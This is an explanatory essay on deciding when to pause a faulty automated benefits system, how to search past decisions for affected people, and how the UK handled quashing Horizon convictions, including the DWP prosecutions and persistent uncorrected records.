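Pausing the whole system would cost about £115,000 a week and would prevent less than £12,000 of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the agency were certain of the fault. Pausing it only for claimants with fortnightly pay would cost £5,770.

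| | All harm reversible except £150 per error | One error in 50 also leads to an eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per week if the fault is real | £11,540 | £42,310 |
| Cost per week of a partial pause | £5,770 | £5,770 |
| Pause if the chance of a real fault is above | 50% | 14% |

In the second column, each eviction counts as £20,000 of harm, which adds an average of £400 to each wrong decision. If the agency thinks there is a 40% chance the fault is real, it should keep the system running based on the first column but pause it based on the second. Someone who dislikes putting a price on an eviction can instead calculate the cost of preventing one. At a 40% chance, the partial pause would prevent about 0.6 evictions a week, at roughly £9,400 each.

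If each error costs the claimant £900 in benefits and the agency never repays the money, that harm has not been reversed, so the £900 also belongs in *H*. The threshold in the first column would then fall from 50% to about 7%.

Often a quick check makes the pause unnecessary. An official could reread ten cases of claimants with fortnightly pay in a day, during which the fault, if real, would add about 15 wrong decisions. If the fault makes 40% of such decisions wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.6%. Finding all ten correct would therefore cut the estimated chance that the fault is real from 40% to about 0.4%, provided the official can reliably recognise an error. But if the suspected fault affects only 2% of cases, the same result would cut the estimate only to about 35%. Deciding whether to pause is hardest when errors are rare, or when the right answer takes months to arrive.

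Assuming that staff decide correctly may also be too generous, since even Michigan's fraud findings with human involvement were wrong 44% of the time. Sometimes the deployer can pause only the harmful step, for instance by continuing to calculate debts without collecting them. The deployer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the pause while claimants suffer most of the harm from waiting. It would help to agree the threshold for pausing beforehand with someone who isn't responsible for the deployer's budget.

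### Searching past decisions

Fixing the software protects future claimants. To find everyone a confirmed fault has already affected, the deployer needs a *look-back*, a search of past decisions.

The deployer can replay past decisions to find everyone affected only if it has kept, for each decision, the inputs the system received, the software version, the result, what the deployer did about it, and enough personal details to find the person. The current file isn't a good substitute for the original inputs. If a clerk has since corrected a claimant's wage, a replay using the current file will give the right answer, and the search will miss that claimant.

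The records also have to survive until someone finds the fault, which took about 20 years with Horizon. Privacy law may require a deployer to delete some of them sooner, so the deployer should at least decide which fields a future look-back would need. Otherwise, missing records can harm the victims. Some people were convicted over Capture, the Post Office's accounting software before Horizon. According to the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board's *Issues of Major Concern* (2026), the Post Office argues that their appeals come too late, partly because the records no longer exist. The board, which advises the government on redress, calls this argument "thoroughly inadequate".

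The deployer should select cases based on how the fault works, including everyone it could have affected since the faulty code first ran. This includes people who never complained, as well as those who settled, confessed or have since died. If the benefits software had been wrong for three years, the agency would recheck all 30,000 decisions about people with fortnightly pay and find 12,000 errors.

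It should then audit some of the other 570,000 decisions to test whether the selection was too narrow. Even if 3,000 random cases showed no errors of this kind, there could still be up to about 570 missed victims, according to the audit formula given earlier.

Many deployers would find it easier to announce the fault and invite people to apply, but this could miss most of those affected. Even if very successful publicity got 30% of the 12,000 to respond, compared with the 5% who complained originally, 8,400 people would still get nothing, many for the same reasons that kept them from complaining. The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board describes victims so traumatised or old that they can't engage with any scheme. Where the deployer already has the evidence, it can correct the decision without an application, as HMRC did when it automatically restored some Child Benefit payments.

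### The search for Horizon convictions

In May 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions in England and Wales without requiring anyone to apply. Officials then had to work out whose they were, which was hard even for something as formal as a criminal conviction. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service supplied 944 records, of which 40 lacked enough information, such as a full name or date of birth, to trace the conviction.

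Another 58 people contacted the ministry themselves, and it could trace relevant convictions for 50 of them. These 50 made up about 5% of the 954 people it was considering by March 2025, and were included only because they had come forward. Inviting people to come forward is useful alongside a search of the records, but would be a poor substitute for it.

Royal Mail, which used to own the Post Office, also held records but had been left out. It later told the ministry about roughly 700 old prosecutions, according to the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board's *Report of twenty-third meeting* (2025). Most concerned delivery staff, but the ministry found 43 people it hadn't known about and needed to assess. By the end of 2025, it had assessed 1,002 people and found that 611 had at least one quashed conviction, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). Of the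 611, 29 were found to qualify only after their first assessment.

#### The prosecutions outside the definition

The 2024 law covered convictions that the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service had obtained. But the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, had also prosecuted about 100 Post Office staff, mostly for cashing stolen benefit books, and those convictions still stand. The Independent reports that the Post Office's investigators had shared information with the department.

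In a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2024), the government said that most DWP convictions relied on physical evidence and that, where Horizon data appeared, it was "corroborative of, rather than essential to, the case". The Department for Work and Pensions' *Independent Assurance Reviewer sought to examine DWP’s activities* says that since 2022 officials have searched archives, reviewed thousands of files and written to courts, and have found no case in which the data was essential. It lists the evidence as surveillance, handwriting analysis, witness statements and stolen benefit books found at post offices.

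Much of this evidence may be sound, since a stolen benefit book in a drawer doesn't depend on accounting software. But the advisory board says that many cases now lack the records needed to check whether Horizon affected them, and that juries rarely, if ever, tested the admissions people made. Gaydio's *Scandal within a scandal*, a Sky News report, describes Roger Allen, who pleaded guilty to theft and went to prison in 2004. His family say he did so after a suggestion that the charges against his wife would be dropped. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, found grounds for an appeal, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction in 2021, and he died in 2024.

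The board would prefer to ask whether the branch was using Horizon at the time. Officials can look that up, but to decide whether Horizon evidence was essential, they have to reconstruct a prosecution from 20 years ago. Scotland's law uses the board's preferred test, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*. By February 2026, officials there had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions. The board adds that the Scottish law would have covered cases brought on the DWP's behalf, because one public prosecutor brings all prosecutions in Scotland.

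A look-back can use one test to decide whose case to examine and a stricter one to decide whose conviction to overturn. This addresses the objection that a simple test will clear some guilty people, which may be a bigger problem for the DWP cases if their physical evidence is as good as the department says. The DWP cases should have been in the search from the start because Horizon could have influenced them, even if an independent reader of the files later concluded that most of the convictions were safe.

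Independent scrutiny has been slow. Lord Sikka asked in 2024, in the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament), whether anyone independent had reviewed the cases and whether the victims had been invited to respond. The department announced a review in August 2025 and advertised for a reviewer in March 2026, but had not appointed one by late July. It attributed the delay to the change of prime minister.

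The reviewer will assess whether the department's own search was "thorough and robust", and people will be able to submit information. The advisory board thinks this scope is far too narrow and wants someone to examine whether the convictions are safe. The department replies that it has no power to review convictions and tells people to apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, so it is again up to each affected person to come forward.

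### Why known errors stay uncorrected

Even an official admission of error may not change the record. *Uncorrected* (Freilich and Price, 2026) collects American examples. A county office listed the wrong owner for Craig Adams's house and admitted the mistake, but said state law prevented it from correcting the record. A man failed to get a security clearance because an FBI file wrongly recorded that he had called himself a communist on the radio. A trial court agreed that the file was wrong but couldn't make the FBI correct it. Congress ordered the Federal Emergency Management Agency to update its faulty flood maps every five years, and the agency has updated fewer than half of them on schedule.

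Freilich and Price blame weak public and private correction systems, poor communication between institutions, and too much reliance on self-interest, all of which can spoil a look-back. An agency may cancel a false fraud finding in its own database after a credit bureau, another department or a background-check company has already copied it. The person affected has the strongest reason to track down every copy but often can't know who has one. A risk model trained on the old findings may also keep flagging similar people as suspicious.

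The deployer should therefore keep a list of everyone who received each decision, send them the correction, and ask them to confirm they have made it. It should also remove the false findings from any training data. The deployer can do all of this before it finds the person affected. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice had no current address for 29 people with quashed convictions, but it said it would amend their criminal records anyway.
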